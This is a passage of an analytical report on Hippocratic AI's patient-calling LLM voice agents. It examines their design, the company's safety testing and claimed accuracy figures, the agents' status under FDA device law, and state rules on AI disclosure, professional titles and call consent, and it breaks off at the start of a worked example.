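# Hippocratic AI and the regulation of LLM agents in patient care

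## What Hippocratic AI's agents do and how the company tests them

Hippocratic AI is a US company that supplies hospitals, insurers and drug companies with voice agents that talk to patients by phone. Each is an LLM agent, which is software that uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to carry out a task by itself. The agents check on people after a hospital stay, remind them about overdue screenings, book appointments and explain insurance benefits. The company calls them "non-diagnostic", meaning that they do not diagnose or prescribe. The term is not a legal category, but the limit matters in law because software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device unless a statutory exclusion applies.

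The company launched publicly in 2023 and had raised $404 million by January 2026, according to its profile in a release from the consulting firm BCG (2026). On its website, Hippocratic AI names WellSpan Health, OhioHealth and Cincinnati Children's among its customers and reports more than 1,000 specialised agents and more than 200 million "patient interactions", a term it does not define there. Pennic (2026) reported in *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* that WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, agreed in July 2026 to extend the agents across its inpatient and outpatient care.

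The agents appeal to hospitals mostly because they make calls that nobody was making. *Healthcare's Age of Abundance* (2026), a white paper by Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI from an event that the company hosted, describes 1,700 patients who were overdue for lung scans and had ignored texts and letters. An agent called them, 249 re-engaged, and one turned out to have cancer. Cincinnati Children's had completed fewer than 2% of its health-risk calls to Spanish-speaking families before using the agent, and completed more than 40% with it. These accounts come from a seller and its satisfied customers and have no comparison group, though the gap in calls they describe is real enough.

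The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. States license nurses and doctors and decide what counts as practising nursing or medicine. Courts decide, mostly under state law, who pays compensation when a patient is harmed.

### A call after discharge

Hippocratic AI's agents call patients who have recently left the hospital, for example after pneumonia. By the company's account, the software first draws a list of these patients from the hospital's electronic records. The agent then calls each patient, confirms who has answered, and follows the hospital's protocol. It asks whether the patient is taking the prescribed medicines and how the symptoms are developing, and it checks for warning signs. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's main technical paper, reports that discharge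 calls often run past 60 turns.

If a patient mentions feeling breathless, the agent asks follow-up questions to establish whether it can safely continue or should hand the call to a human nurse, which is called escalation (Mukherjee, 2025, *Polaris 4*). In the examples that accompany Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, breathlessness with chest pain requires an immediate transfer, while mild knee pain after exercise is only noted for the next visit.

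When the call ends, the software writes the outcome into the patient's record. It fills in any forms twice, once during the conversation and once from the full transcript, because patients sometimes answer questions late, out of order or inconsistently. Most calls are never passed to a human staff member. Bhimani, the company's chief medical officer, wrote in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025) that more than 95% of calls can run on "auto-pilot".

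The Polaris system conducts the call. A speech recogniser turns the patient's words into text, a main language model composes the reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Specialist models support the main model, each with one narrow job. The medication model compares what the patient reports taking with the prescription and with maximum safe doses. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin mentions buying ibuprofen, the system should flag the risk of bleeding. Another model compares lab values with the normal range and the patient's earlier results, and others check for signs that the call needs a human. For sensitive actions, the system can pause until a check finishes.

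*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes this design with a main model of 70 to 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The main model in Polaris 5 has 700 billion parameters and works with about 30 other models. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced a successor, Polaris 6 Ultra, in November.

Using so many models is meant to provide redundancy. A single model that must follow a script, reassure a worried patient and keep track of a dose limit over 60 turns will sometimes fail at one of these tasks, and a separate checker may catch the error. How much safety this adds depends on whether the checkers fail on different calls from the main model. They all work from the same transcript, so a drug name that the speech recogniser mishears can cause errors in all of them at once. To address this weakness, the company's engineers added a model that rechecks single-word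 answers, where "no" and "now" sound alike. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it cut errors on such answers from 2.4% to 0.2%.

The company bars its agents from diagnosing, prescribing, or handling hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two. Distressed people may still reach the agents, so the agents must recognise a caller who is thinking of suicide and transfer that caller.

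*Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, an NEJM AI podcast interview, includes an account related to the hospice exclusion. Shah, the company's co-founder and chief executive, declines to call the agent a nurse. He described a hospice-related use in which the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed. This admission is more credible than most of what the company publishes because he was describing a failure of his own product. The company's safety grades would not have detected this kind of shortfall, since they rank wrong advice by the harm it could do.

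### The tests and their results

Since 2024, Hippocratic AI has tested its agents mainly by recruiting US-licensed clinicians to talk to them while playing patients and to judge the responses. For the 2024 paper, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians rated the system on medical safety, clinical readiness, patient education, conversational quality and bedside manner. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that it performed on a par with human nurses overall. The company has since replaced the system several times, so this result is out of date. Average ratings are also a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors.

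A later and larger study, the 2025 company preprint *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, covers about 307,000 test calls by 6,234 clinicians across four versions of the system. The clinicians flagged anything that worried them. The company's own nurses then judged whether each concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians settled the difficult cases. The five possible grades were correct, wrong but harmless, potential minor harm, potential severe harm, and potential death. Correct advice rose from about 80% before the first Polaris to 98.75% for Polaris 2.0 and 99.38% for Polaris 3.0. Advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.10% for Polaris 2.0 to zero for Polaris 3.0.

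The reported figures differ between accounts. In their 2026 account of the validation study, Mukherjee and colleagues report 6,527 clinicians and a final accuracy of 99.58%. The same paper gives Polaris 1.0's rate of correct advice as 93.23%, while the preprint gives 96.79%. Every version shows accuracy improving, but the figures are too inconsistent for a hospital to compare releases to a hundredth of a percentage point.

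The April 2026 paper reports the company's best-known number, a "clinical safety score" of 99.9% for a system deployed across more than 10 million real patient calls. It also includes a more informative comparison, between the error rates of Polaris 4's main model alone and those of the full system.

| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab values and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
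| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Recognising medical speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The GPT-4o column is the least useful because OpenAI released that model in May 2024, almost two years before the paper. Hippocratic AI defends the choice by saying that developers of voice agents still widely used it. The other two columns are the best available evidence for the design. They show that the specialist models cut the medication error rate from about one in 32 to one in 10,000, but don't improve speech recognition, where the error rate stays at 7.3%. The agent has to make up for those errors by asking again, and the paper reports a separate 2.0% error rate for clarifying and recovering from misunderstandings.

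The company compared Polaris 5 with newer rivals, including GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are small, fast models. It left the strongest reasoning models out of the voice scores because they answer too slowly for a telephone call. The test sets are small, with about 160 samples for an average task and 300 for drug safety. The escalation set is larger, with 3,400 call transcripts, each labelled by three nurses. Hippocratic AI reports 99.75% correct detection on that set, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.54% to 99.87%, so the system got eight or nine transcripts wrong. This 0.25% error rate is higher than the 0.07% for Polaris 4, but the two rates come from different material and neither generalizes well beyond it, so the difference is weak evidence that the newer system is worse.

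Escalation matters more than the other rows because a missed emergency is the most serious error. In August 2025 the agents escalated 0.77% of connected calls, either at once or for review within 24 hours, down from 3.4% in June. Mukherjee and colleagues present the fall as fewer needless transfers. That may well be right, but the rate would also fall if the agents missed more emergencies. The error rate of 0.07% is also not as small as it looks, because so few calls need a human. If it is a share of all calls, every error was a missed escalation, and every escalation made was warranted, then the agents missed about one in twelve of the calls that needed a person (0.07 out of 0.84). This is the worst reading, and the company graded all these errors as harmless. The paper does not give the separate figures for missed and needless escalations that would settle the question.

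### What 99.9% is a percentage of

The 99.9% is the share with no wrong clinical advice, and the company graded the remaining 0.1% as wrong but harmless. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the figure to "all connected calls" and say that US-licensed physicians and nurses made the assessment. They do not say how many calls those clinicians reviewed, and it is hard to believe that they listened to all 10 million. Language models score every call, but on qualities such as tone, coherence and adherence to policy. The more than 500,000 test calls, in which clinicians played the patient, are separate evidence.

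The paper's table lists results for Polaris 4.0 alongside those for earlier versions. The rows for Polaris 2.0 and 3.0 match the 2025 preprint to the second decimal, so they describe test calls. Either the table combines unlabeled results from live and test calls, or the 99.9% figure also comes from tests. The last row lists human clinicians at 81.16% correct, with no severe harm, but the paper does not explain how the clinicians were tested.

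The same paper reports more than 115 million interactions and more than 10 million calls, a ratio of roughly eleven to one, but does not define "interaction" or explain how interactions relate to calls. An interaction might be a turn in a conversation, an attempted call or a text message. If the ratio still held, the 200 million interactions reported on the company's website would correspond to about 17 million calls.

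The number of errors implied by the 99.9% figure depends on its unit. If it is a rate per call, one call in a thousand contains an error, and 10 million calls contain 10,000. This assumes that the rate was constant and that reviewers caught every error; on the company's grading, all 10,000 would be harmless. A constant rate is a generous assumption, because 1.25% of the advice from the earlier Polaris 2.0 was wrong in testing. At that rate, the more than 1.85 million patient calls that Hippocratic AI made with Polaris 1.0 and 2.0 would alone contain about 23,000 errors, though clinicians who are looking for faults probably provoke more of them than patients do.

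The other example is severe harm, of which the company reports no cases. A small risk could still produce no cases, and how large that risk could be depends on the number of calls checked. If the true chance of a severe error is *p* per call, the chance of finding none in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. For 500,000 calls without a severe error, the bound is 6 per million, or about 60 severe errors in 10 million calls. The calculation assumes that the test calls are a random sample of the calls patients will have, that the system stayed the same throughout, and that graders missed no severe errors.

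The company's half a million test calls do not meet these conditions. Clinicians playing patients are not a random sample of patients, and the total covers several versions, at least one of which gave advice that risked severe harm. The count of zero applies only to the later versions. In the validation study, the final version's advice was 99.58% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.53% to 99.63%, according to the 2026 paper. An interval of that width implies roughly 64,000 calls. The upper bound is then three divided by 64,000, or about 47 per million, nearly eight times the bound for 500,000 calls.

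Nothing published supports using Hippocratic AI's total patient interactions as the denominator for its severe harm rate, though the company's marketing invites this. ITDigest's *Hippocratic AI Launches Two Industry Firsts* reprints the company's release for AI Front Door, which answers incoming calls on any subject. It lists "0.00% severe harm events" in the same sentence as more than 180 million patient interactions. Using that total would lower the upper bound on the rate to one in 60 million and make the agents look much safer. Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI also give a 99.89% safety rate and zero severe harm or death events, without any denominator.

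The word "events" could also mislead, because it suggests something that happened to a patient, while the test grades concern what advice could have done to one. The company reviews incident reports from live use, but the 2026 paper includes no count of them and no description of any follow-up to find out whether patients were harmed.

The testing is still useful. Clinicians playing patients can present emergencies that are rare in ordinary calls and that nobody could ethically stage with real patients. Repeating the tests on each version shows the company where the system fails, and the improvement from 80% is too large to be explained by loose counting. But the company chose the scenarios, employed the nurses who decided which complaints were valid, and selected what to publish. The results are good evidence that Polaris has improved and that the specialist models help, but weak evidence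 of how often the agent will endanger a particular hospital's patients, who may be older, sicker, harder to understand or less articulate than a nurse playing a patient.

### Evidence from outside the company

A brief PubMed search found no randomised trial of the agents and no safety evaluation by people without ties to the company, though trial registries may list one in progress. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study written almost entirely by company staff, measured engagement rather than safety. It analysed 4,415 calls to test whether patients stay on the line longer when the agent recalls details from earlier conversations. Each recalled detail was associated with 2.47 extra minutes, or about half a minute among completed calls, and satisfaction did not change. Longer calls also give the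 agent more chances to recall something, so the cause could run either way.

The closest outside evidence is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, 2025), which tested 31 general-purpose models and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, mostly because the models left something out. Polaris was not among them, and recommending treatment is harder than following a discharge protocol, so the rate does not apply to it. Polaris might still make similar omissions, and a clinician grading a call will notice a wrong dose more readily than a question the agent never asked.

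Academic supporters of the technology want more evidence than the company has so far produced. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) expect voice agents to extend the reach of clinicians, but only if the agents are rigorously validated. The company advertises a 30% reduction in hospital readmissions. A health system could test that figure by randomly assigning discharged patients to a call from the agent, a call from a nurse or its usual follow-up, then counting readmissions, emergency visits and warning signs that the caller missed.

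## Deciding whether an agent is a medical device under FDA rules

US law classifies software by what its maker intends it to do, and one product can have several intended uses. An agent might book a scan and, later in the same call, comment on the patient's chest pain. The booking is almost certainly not a medical device function, but the comment may be one, so a hospital has to go through an agent's functions one at a time. The test has three steps:

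1. Does the intended use meet the definition of a device in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act?
2. If it does, does section 520(o) of the same act exclude the function?
3. If no exclusion applies, does the FDA choose not to enforce the device requirements because the risk is low? The agency calls this enforcement discretion.

### The definition and its exceptions

Section 201(h), which the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reproduces, covers products intended to diagnose disease "or other conditions", or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An agent that persuades a patient to finish a course of antibiotics contributes to treatment, and one that asks about warning signs is meant to prevent more serious illness. Neither has to diagnose or prescribe to meet the definition. Read broadly, the definition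 would cover agents that say much of what nurses tell patients by phone, which is why the exceptions matter so much.

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, lets the agency infer intended use from labels, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design, and the way the maker sells it. The maker's own description, including any disclaimer, is evidence of intended use but does not decide it.

Congress created the exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists exclusions for software that provides administrative support to a health care facility, supports a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeps patient records, or transfers, stores or displays certain data. The lifestyle exclusion covers general wellness products, so it is of little use to a company whose agents call people recovering from pneumonia.

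The act also created the decision-support exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
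- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients cannot use this exemption, because the statute requires that the advice go to a health professional. A nurse who can see the reasons for a recommendation can reject a bad one, but a patient at home usually can't. An agent that talks to patients may also send a nurse a written summary that flags concerns, and that summary might qualify even though the agent's advice to the patient does not.

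In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products. The Congressional Research Service describes the new approach as "somewhat deregulatory". The agency now tolerates software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, which its 2022 guidance had excluded from the decision-support exemption. It is also more lenient toward wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided that their makers do not promote them for managing disease. These changes make little difference to an agent that talks to sick patients, because guidance cannot change the statute. The decision-support exemption still requires that the software support a health care professional, and the wellness exclusion still covers only uses unrelated to disease.

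Enforcement discretion is more promising for Hippocratic AI. *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives weight logging and medication reminders as examples. Makers of such software need not register it or submit it for review. The FDA's policy on software functions treats some symptom questionnaires the same way, including those that suggest what kind of facility a person should go to. The agency focuses on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed, and it applies this approach to generative AI too. However, the agency can change this policy without Congress.

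### What the company claims

Hippocratic AI promises that its agents do not diagnose or prescribe. This promise is about the agents' behavior, and concluding that they are not legally devices would also require an argument about treatment, mitigation and prevention. *Built For Trust*, a company page that answers customers' questions, does not make that argument or mention the FDA.

A brief web search found no statement from Hippocratic AI on whether its agents are medical devices, and no FDA clearance for any of them. The search did not cover the FDA's own databases, and a clearance can go unnoticed for months. The FDA cleared a diabetes product called UpDoc in December 2025, yet the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. BriefGlance's *Hippocratic AI Bolsters Leadership Team Amid Rapid Healthcare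 AI Expansion* reports that in May 2026 the company hired Avik Ray as a vice president to lead its FDA regulatory efforts. The hire could concern the existing agents or a future product.

The company's advertising is hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* offers a "clinical, non-diagnostic" voice product from $9 an hour and an "administrative" one from $5. Because the company prices them separately, it would struggle to argue that the clinical product is administrative support. The same page advertises models that validate dosages and flag dangerous drug interactions. Hippocratic AI's *A Multi-step Process to Ensure Safety* invites visitors to hear a "nuanced clinical evaluation of an ongoing symptom", and an article title in the company's *Specialties* credits the voice AI with detecting early mobility impairment in older adults. The law firm Hogan Lovells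 notes that the FDA typically views screening for a disease, condition or symptom as part of diagnosis.

In its defense, Hippocratic AI can cite its statements to hospitals that the agents follow the hospital's protocol, hand over to a nurse at any red flag and leave final decisions to the care team. A regulator would have to weigh these statements against the advertising. The advertising's specific claims would probably count for more than the general disclaimer, since they describe what the customer is paying for.

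### Five functions put through the test

The answers in this table are readings of the law, not FDA rulings.

| Function | Does it meet the definition? | Exclusion or discretion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a mammogram | No | Administrative support | Not a device |
| Repeating a doctor's instructions before a colonoscopy | Probably not | Discretion is likely if it does | Outside FDA oversight, if the agent adds nothing |
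| Checking an over-the-counter dose against a safe limit | Arguably | No clear exclusion; discretion is possible | Uncertain |
| Escalating a blood pressure of 208/103 | Probably | Decision-support exemption is arguable for the alert to the nurse | Uncertain |
| Triage by AI Front Door | Yes, if it judges urgency | Discretion covers some simple questionnaires | Probably a device; discretion is uncertain |

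Hippocratic AI's mammogram agent encourages women to attend, helps them schedule and answers questions, according to the company's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*. Sandalow and colleagues write that the FDA does not typically regulate AI used for scheduling. This holds even though a mammogram is a diagnostic test, because the software only arranges it. The agent's status is less certain if a caller mentions a lump. A woman with a lump generally needs a diagnostic mammogram rather than a routine screening one, and an agent that chooses between them is judging a symptom.

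An agent that reads a doctor's colonoscopy instructions aloud, such as an order to stop a blood thinner two days before the procedure, adds no medical judgment. But a language model composes its replies, and patients ask things that the order does not cover. Hippocratic AI advertises a "med stoppage" model for these calls because patients are often confused or have unusual questions. If a patient asks about a supplement that the doctor never mentioned, the agent can transfer the call or give treatment advice that no doctor has given. A hospital can keep this function outside the definition of a medical device by requiring a transfer whenever a patient names a medicine that is not in the order.

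**Checking an over-the-counter dose.** A patient could add up the tablets they have taken and compare the total with the limit on the packet without help, which is a fair argument for enforcement discretion. But the purpose is still to make drug treatment safe for a particular person. The case for device status is stronger if the limit depends on the patient's kidneys, age or other medicines, because the software then works out an individual dose. Mistakes can also be serious, since an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) can destroy the liver and the agent may mishear what the patient took. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) gives the company's latest figures from 2,778 real calls that clinicians reviewed. Misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, or about one in 500.

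*Closing HEDIS Blood Pressure Management Gaps and Preventing Hypertensive Crises* (Bhimani) describes an agent's call to a 78-year-old woman whose blood pressure had been high at her last visit and who had received no follow-up. The agent guided her through using her home monitor, which showed 208/103. She reported no emergency symptoms, but the agent recognised the reading as dangerous and immediately escalated it to a triage nurse.

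Alerting the nurse was plainly the right thing to do, but it may also have been a device function. The exclusion for transferring data does not cover software that interprets the data, and the agent interpreted the number. The title of the case study even refers to preventing hypertensive crises, and prevention is one of the purposes in the statute. The company could reply that the nurse who received the alert could judge the reading for herself, as the decision-support exemption requires. That is a reasonable argument, although Sandalow and colleagues note that the 2022 guidance cast doubt on whether tools for time-sensitive situations qualify. The argument also covers only the calls that the agent escalates. If another patient reads out 175/98 and the agent continues its script, it has made a judgment that no nurse reviews.

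Escalation makes the agent safer, but it is also the function that looks most like diagnosis. Innolitics' *Is my software a medical device?* describes a mental-health platform that wanted to monitor users' messages for signs of self-harm. A regulator outside the US had already treated the feature as a diagnostic device, and the platform's maker withdrew it from that market. A hospital should not respond by asking for less escalation, because an agent that ignored a blood pressure of 208/103 would be worse for patients whatever its legal status.

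**Triage by AI Front Door.** Hippocratic AI launched AI Front Door, its agent for incoming calls, in April 2026. In a summary of its website, the company lists triage among the product's tasks and describes it as "Delivering Care – not just navigation". In its launch release on Business Wire, the company does not use the word triage, but promises that the product can handle any topic "from scheduling to clinical needs".

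Whether a triage agent is a medical device depends largely on what "triage" means. The company's agents already use "triage grids" to send patients to the right kind of specialist, which is close to administrative work if the hospital writes the grid. But deciding whether a caller with chest pain should phone 911, see a doctor tomorrow or wait requires judging how ill the caller is. The FDA may still exercise enforcement discretion, as it does for some symptom questionnaires. However, a questionnaire has fixed questions and outcomes that someone can check in advance, which isn't possible with an open conversation. Callers to AI Front Door can raise any subject, whereas the hospital chooses the subject of a discharge call.

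The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warns that open-ended output can make it hard to confirm the limits of a device's intended use, and therefore hard to classify the device by risk. The agency revisited generative AI devices in a 2026 discussion paper, and any resulting rule could change the answers in the table.

### Bedside intuition and cough detection

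Polaris 6 Ultra's main new feature is called "bedside intuition". According to Pennic, while the agent is speaking one sentence, the model silently plans the next, assessing the patient's emotional resistance and adjusting its pace. Reluctance to talk is not a disease, so this much is a conversational skill and not an inference about a medical condition, even though the feature's name suggests that the system senses what is wrong with a patient.

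The system logs each planning decision so that a hospital's medical director can see which risks the model "flagged or deferred". This leaves some doubt about the planning step, because if any of those risks are clinical, that step also determines which symptoms the agent pursues now and which it leaves for later. A hospital can read the logs to find out whether the risks include clinical ones.

Cough detection, introduced in Polaris 5.0, raises a harder legal problem and has attracted less notice. Hippocratic AI advertises that the system can distinguish whooping, barking, wet and dry coughs, and that this "unlocks at-home respiratory assessment". A whooping cough suggests pertussis and a barking one suggests croup, so classifying coughs this way comes close to diagnosis. The feature also analyses a sound rather than the patient's words, which could rule out the decision-support exemption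 even if only a nurse received the result.

### UpDoc and the route through clearance

UpDoc is the closest example of a patient-facing LLM agent that went through FDA review. A doctor or other provider, rather than the LLM, sets the plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes, including rules for raising or lowering the insulin dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings and other data by voice or chat, and UpDoc returns the next instruction under the plan. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first software medical device with a patient-facing LLM.

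The FDA received UpDoc's application on September 29, 2025 and cleared it on December 23. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists the product under "Calculator, Drug Dose". In a 510(k) review, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's decision summary compares UpDoc with the d-Nav System, which the technology vendor IntuitionLabs describes as an insulin dose calculator that does not hold conversations. The FDA therefore cleared a new way to deliver a doctor's insulin plan. It did not clear a chatbot to advise on diabetes, and it did not compare UpDoc with a nurse on the telephone.

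The example is awkward for Hippocratic AI because UpDoc's maker could also reasonably say that its agent does not diagnose or prescribe, since a doctor has already done both. The product is still a device, so an agent does not fall outside FDA regulation just because a doctor decides and the agent only follows instructions. However, UpDoc carries a more immediate risk than most of Hippocratic AI's calls, since a wrong insulin dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, so its clearance does not show that a routine discharge call is a device.

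It also weakens the complaint that device rules cannot accommodate software that changes every few months. The FDA cleared a plan for future modifications along with the product, so UpDoc's maker can make changes that follow the plan without a new application. Hippocratic AI, which went from Polaris 5.0 to Polaris 6 Ultra in about six months, could ask for a similar plan, though such a plan has to stay within the cleared intended use. RecovryAI, another company with a patient-facing generative AI product, is also seeking FDA authorization. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency gave the product breakthrough designation in March 2026, which brings closer help from reviewers but does not permit the company to sell it.

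### How much oversight is enough

Supporters of light oversight can point out that most of these tasks are narrow and that many patients would otherwise get no call. Developers complain that the FDA's review pathways are slow and unclear, and Sandalow and colleagues report that some have abandoned promising tools because of the expense. The agency is also short of staff, with about 2,500 fewer people in September 2025 than in 2023, a fall of nearly 15%. If its reviewers had to assess agents that make appointment calls, they would have less time for software that reads scans.

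The opposing argument is that a test based on intended use rewards careful wording. The same brief describes developers who avoid explicit medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, while the public may not realise that nobody has reviewed the tools. Looser guidance allows more products to reach patients with only their makers' testing.

The case for light oversight is convincing for booking and for reading out a doctor's instructions. It is much weaker when the agent decides whether a nurse hears about a symptom, because a missed emergency can do just as much harm when the agent's task is narrow. Device status would also create a public record of reported harm, since device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and the FDA publishes the reports. Hippocratic AI claims on its home page that there have been zero incidents of harm in more than 323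 million patient interactions, but outsiders have no comparable public record to check this against. Clearance might still leave the agents without clinical trial evidence, because a 510(k) review often requires no trial.

A hospital can ask Hippocratic AI for a written analysis of each function it plans to use, including the grounds for any exclusion or enforcement discretion. If the analysis leaves doubt, as it probably will for blood pressure readings and triage, the company can ask the FDA for its view under section 513(g) of the act. The hospital can ask to see the reply before the agent takes its first call.

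## Deciding what patients must be told

An agent's FDA status has little effect on what a patient hears on a call. Other laws, most of them state laws less than two years old, determine whether the agent must say that it is AI, whether it may use a professional title, whether the patient must agree to the call beforehand, and whether the patient can reach a human. These laws bind different parties, so a hospital can comply with one and break another on the same call.

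### Saying that the caller is AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), usually called AB 3030, took effect on January 1, 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. On an audio call, the patient must hear at both the start and the end that AI generated the communication. Communications about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters need no notice.

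A call to book a mammogram therefore needs no notice, while a call about blood pressure does. But if a woman booking a mammogram mentions a lump, it is too late to give an opening notice. A hospital can avoid this problem by having the agent identify itself at the start of every call.

AB 3030 makes an exception for messages that a licensed professional has "read and reviewed". This suits a letter that AI drafts and a nurse approves, but it is hard to apply to a live conversation because the agent composes each reply while the patient waits. The statute does not expressly require the review to happen before the patient receives the message, so a nurse could arguably read the transcript the next day. But a hospital would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the patient would have gone through the call without being told that they were talking to an AI.

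AB 3030 does not name insurers, drug companies or software developers, so an insurer's agent could ask a Californian the same questions about the same pills without giving notice under the act. *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024) gives the penalty for those the act covers as up to $25,000 per violation.

Texas requires less at the time of the call. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires a provider that uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment to disclose this to the patient by the day it first provides the service, except in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. One form at a first appointment could probably cover a call months later. Patients cannot sue under the rule. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000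 to $200,000 per violation, depending mainly on whether the provider could have corrected it.

A separate Texas law requires practitioners to disclose AI they use for diagnosis, as TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* explains. A hospital using a "non-diagnostic" agent would presumably argue that this law does not apply.

In Utah, most businesses have to disclose AI only when a person clearly asks about it. But the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires members of licensed occupations to disclose it aloud at the start of a conversation in which the AI collects health data or gives medical advice. A medication call fits that description. The duty falls on "an individual providing services in a regulated occupation", so a hospital might argue that no individual nurse or doctor was providing the service when the agent phoned.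 The hospital has little reason to risk this, because each violation can cost up to $2,500 and Utah does not penalise disclosure failures if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation.

### Using a professional title

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. It extends the state's existing limits on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or conversations. It also bans any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Unlike AB 3030, it applies directly to Hippocratic AI. Each use is a separate violation, so an agent that introduced itself as a registered nurse on 10,000 calls would produce at least 10,000 violations.

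An agent that says "this is your cardiology nurse" plainly breaks this law. "AI nurse" is a harder case, because a patient who hears it may not think a human is speaking. Whether it is legal then depends on whether California's older rules on nursing titles cover the phrase. An agent could also break the law without using a title, for example by saying that the care team has assessed a patient's symptoms when no licensed person has.

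AB 489 regulates the words an AI system uses but not how its voice sounds. Pennic reports that Polaris 6 Ultra answers in 278 milliseconds, which may be too fast for patients to recognize it as a machine by its pauses. A warm, quick voice with a human first name and no title is probably lawful, even if some patients mistake it for a nurse.

Travis Nelson, an Oregon state representative and registered nurse, introduced a bill to keep AI tools from being called "nurse" at all. He was responding to tools billed as doing much of nurses' work, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Ensuring that AI tools aren't called 'nurse'*. The Senate narrowed the bill, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) now bars nonhuman entities from using eight specific titles, including registered nurse, licensed practical nurse and nurse practitioner. The word "nurse" by itself is not on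 the list, so this law alone would not stop a company from offering an "AI nurse" in Oregon.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026), in force since June 11, 2026, bars any nonhuman entity from using the title "nurse" or any other words or signs to indicate that it is one. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report* (2026) lists no testimony against the bill. Supporters argued that patients deserve to know who or what is advising them, and that AI cannot be held accountable when something goes wrong.

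### Agreeing to the call

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules. The FCC (2024) unanimously confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so a hospital generally needs a patient's "prior express consent" before an agent calls a mobile phone.

Consent rules are looser for health care messages than for telemarketing, which requires written consent. National Law Review's *FCC Affirms that Health Plans and Providers Cannot Offer Post-Call Opt-Out* explains that health care messages from organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, require consent when sent to a mobile phone, but the consent need not be written. The same messages to a home landline require no consent, though the FCC limits the number of calls and requires a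 way to opt out.

A further exemption removes the need for consent on mobile phones too. JD Supra's *A Band-Aid Remedy* lists the exempt purposes, including prescription notifications and follow-up after discharge to prevent readmission, which are typical work for Hippocratic AI's agents. The call must be free to the patient and last less than a minute, and LexBlog gives a limit of one call a day and three a week. Discharge calls often run well past a minute, so the hospital needs consent before the agent dials. The FCC affirmed the need for prior consent when it turned down requests from the insurer Anthem.

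A patient who consented to automated calls years ago may have expected a recorded appointment reminder, not a conversation with an AI about her medicines. The FCC (2020) requires almost all artificial-voice messages to identify the caller at the start, but a patient can know which hospital is calling without knowing whether a human is speaking.

The consent rule covers only calls that a hospital makes, so it does not apply when a patient phones the hospital and reaches AI Front Door. In California, AB 3030 still applies once the patient and the agent discuss her health.

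### A medication call in California and elsewhere

Suppose a California hospital has an LLM agent call a woman's mobile phone a week after she leaves the hospital to ask whether she is taking a new blood thinner.

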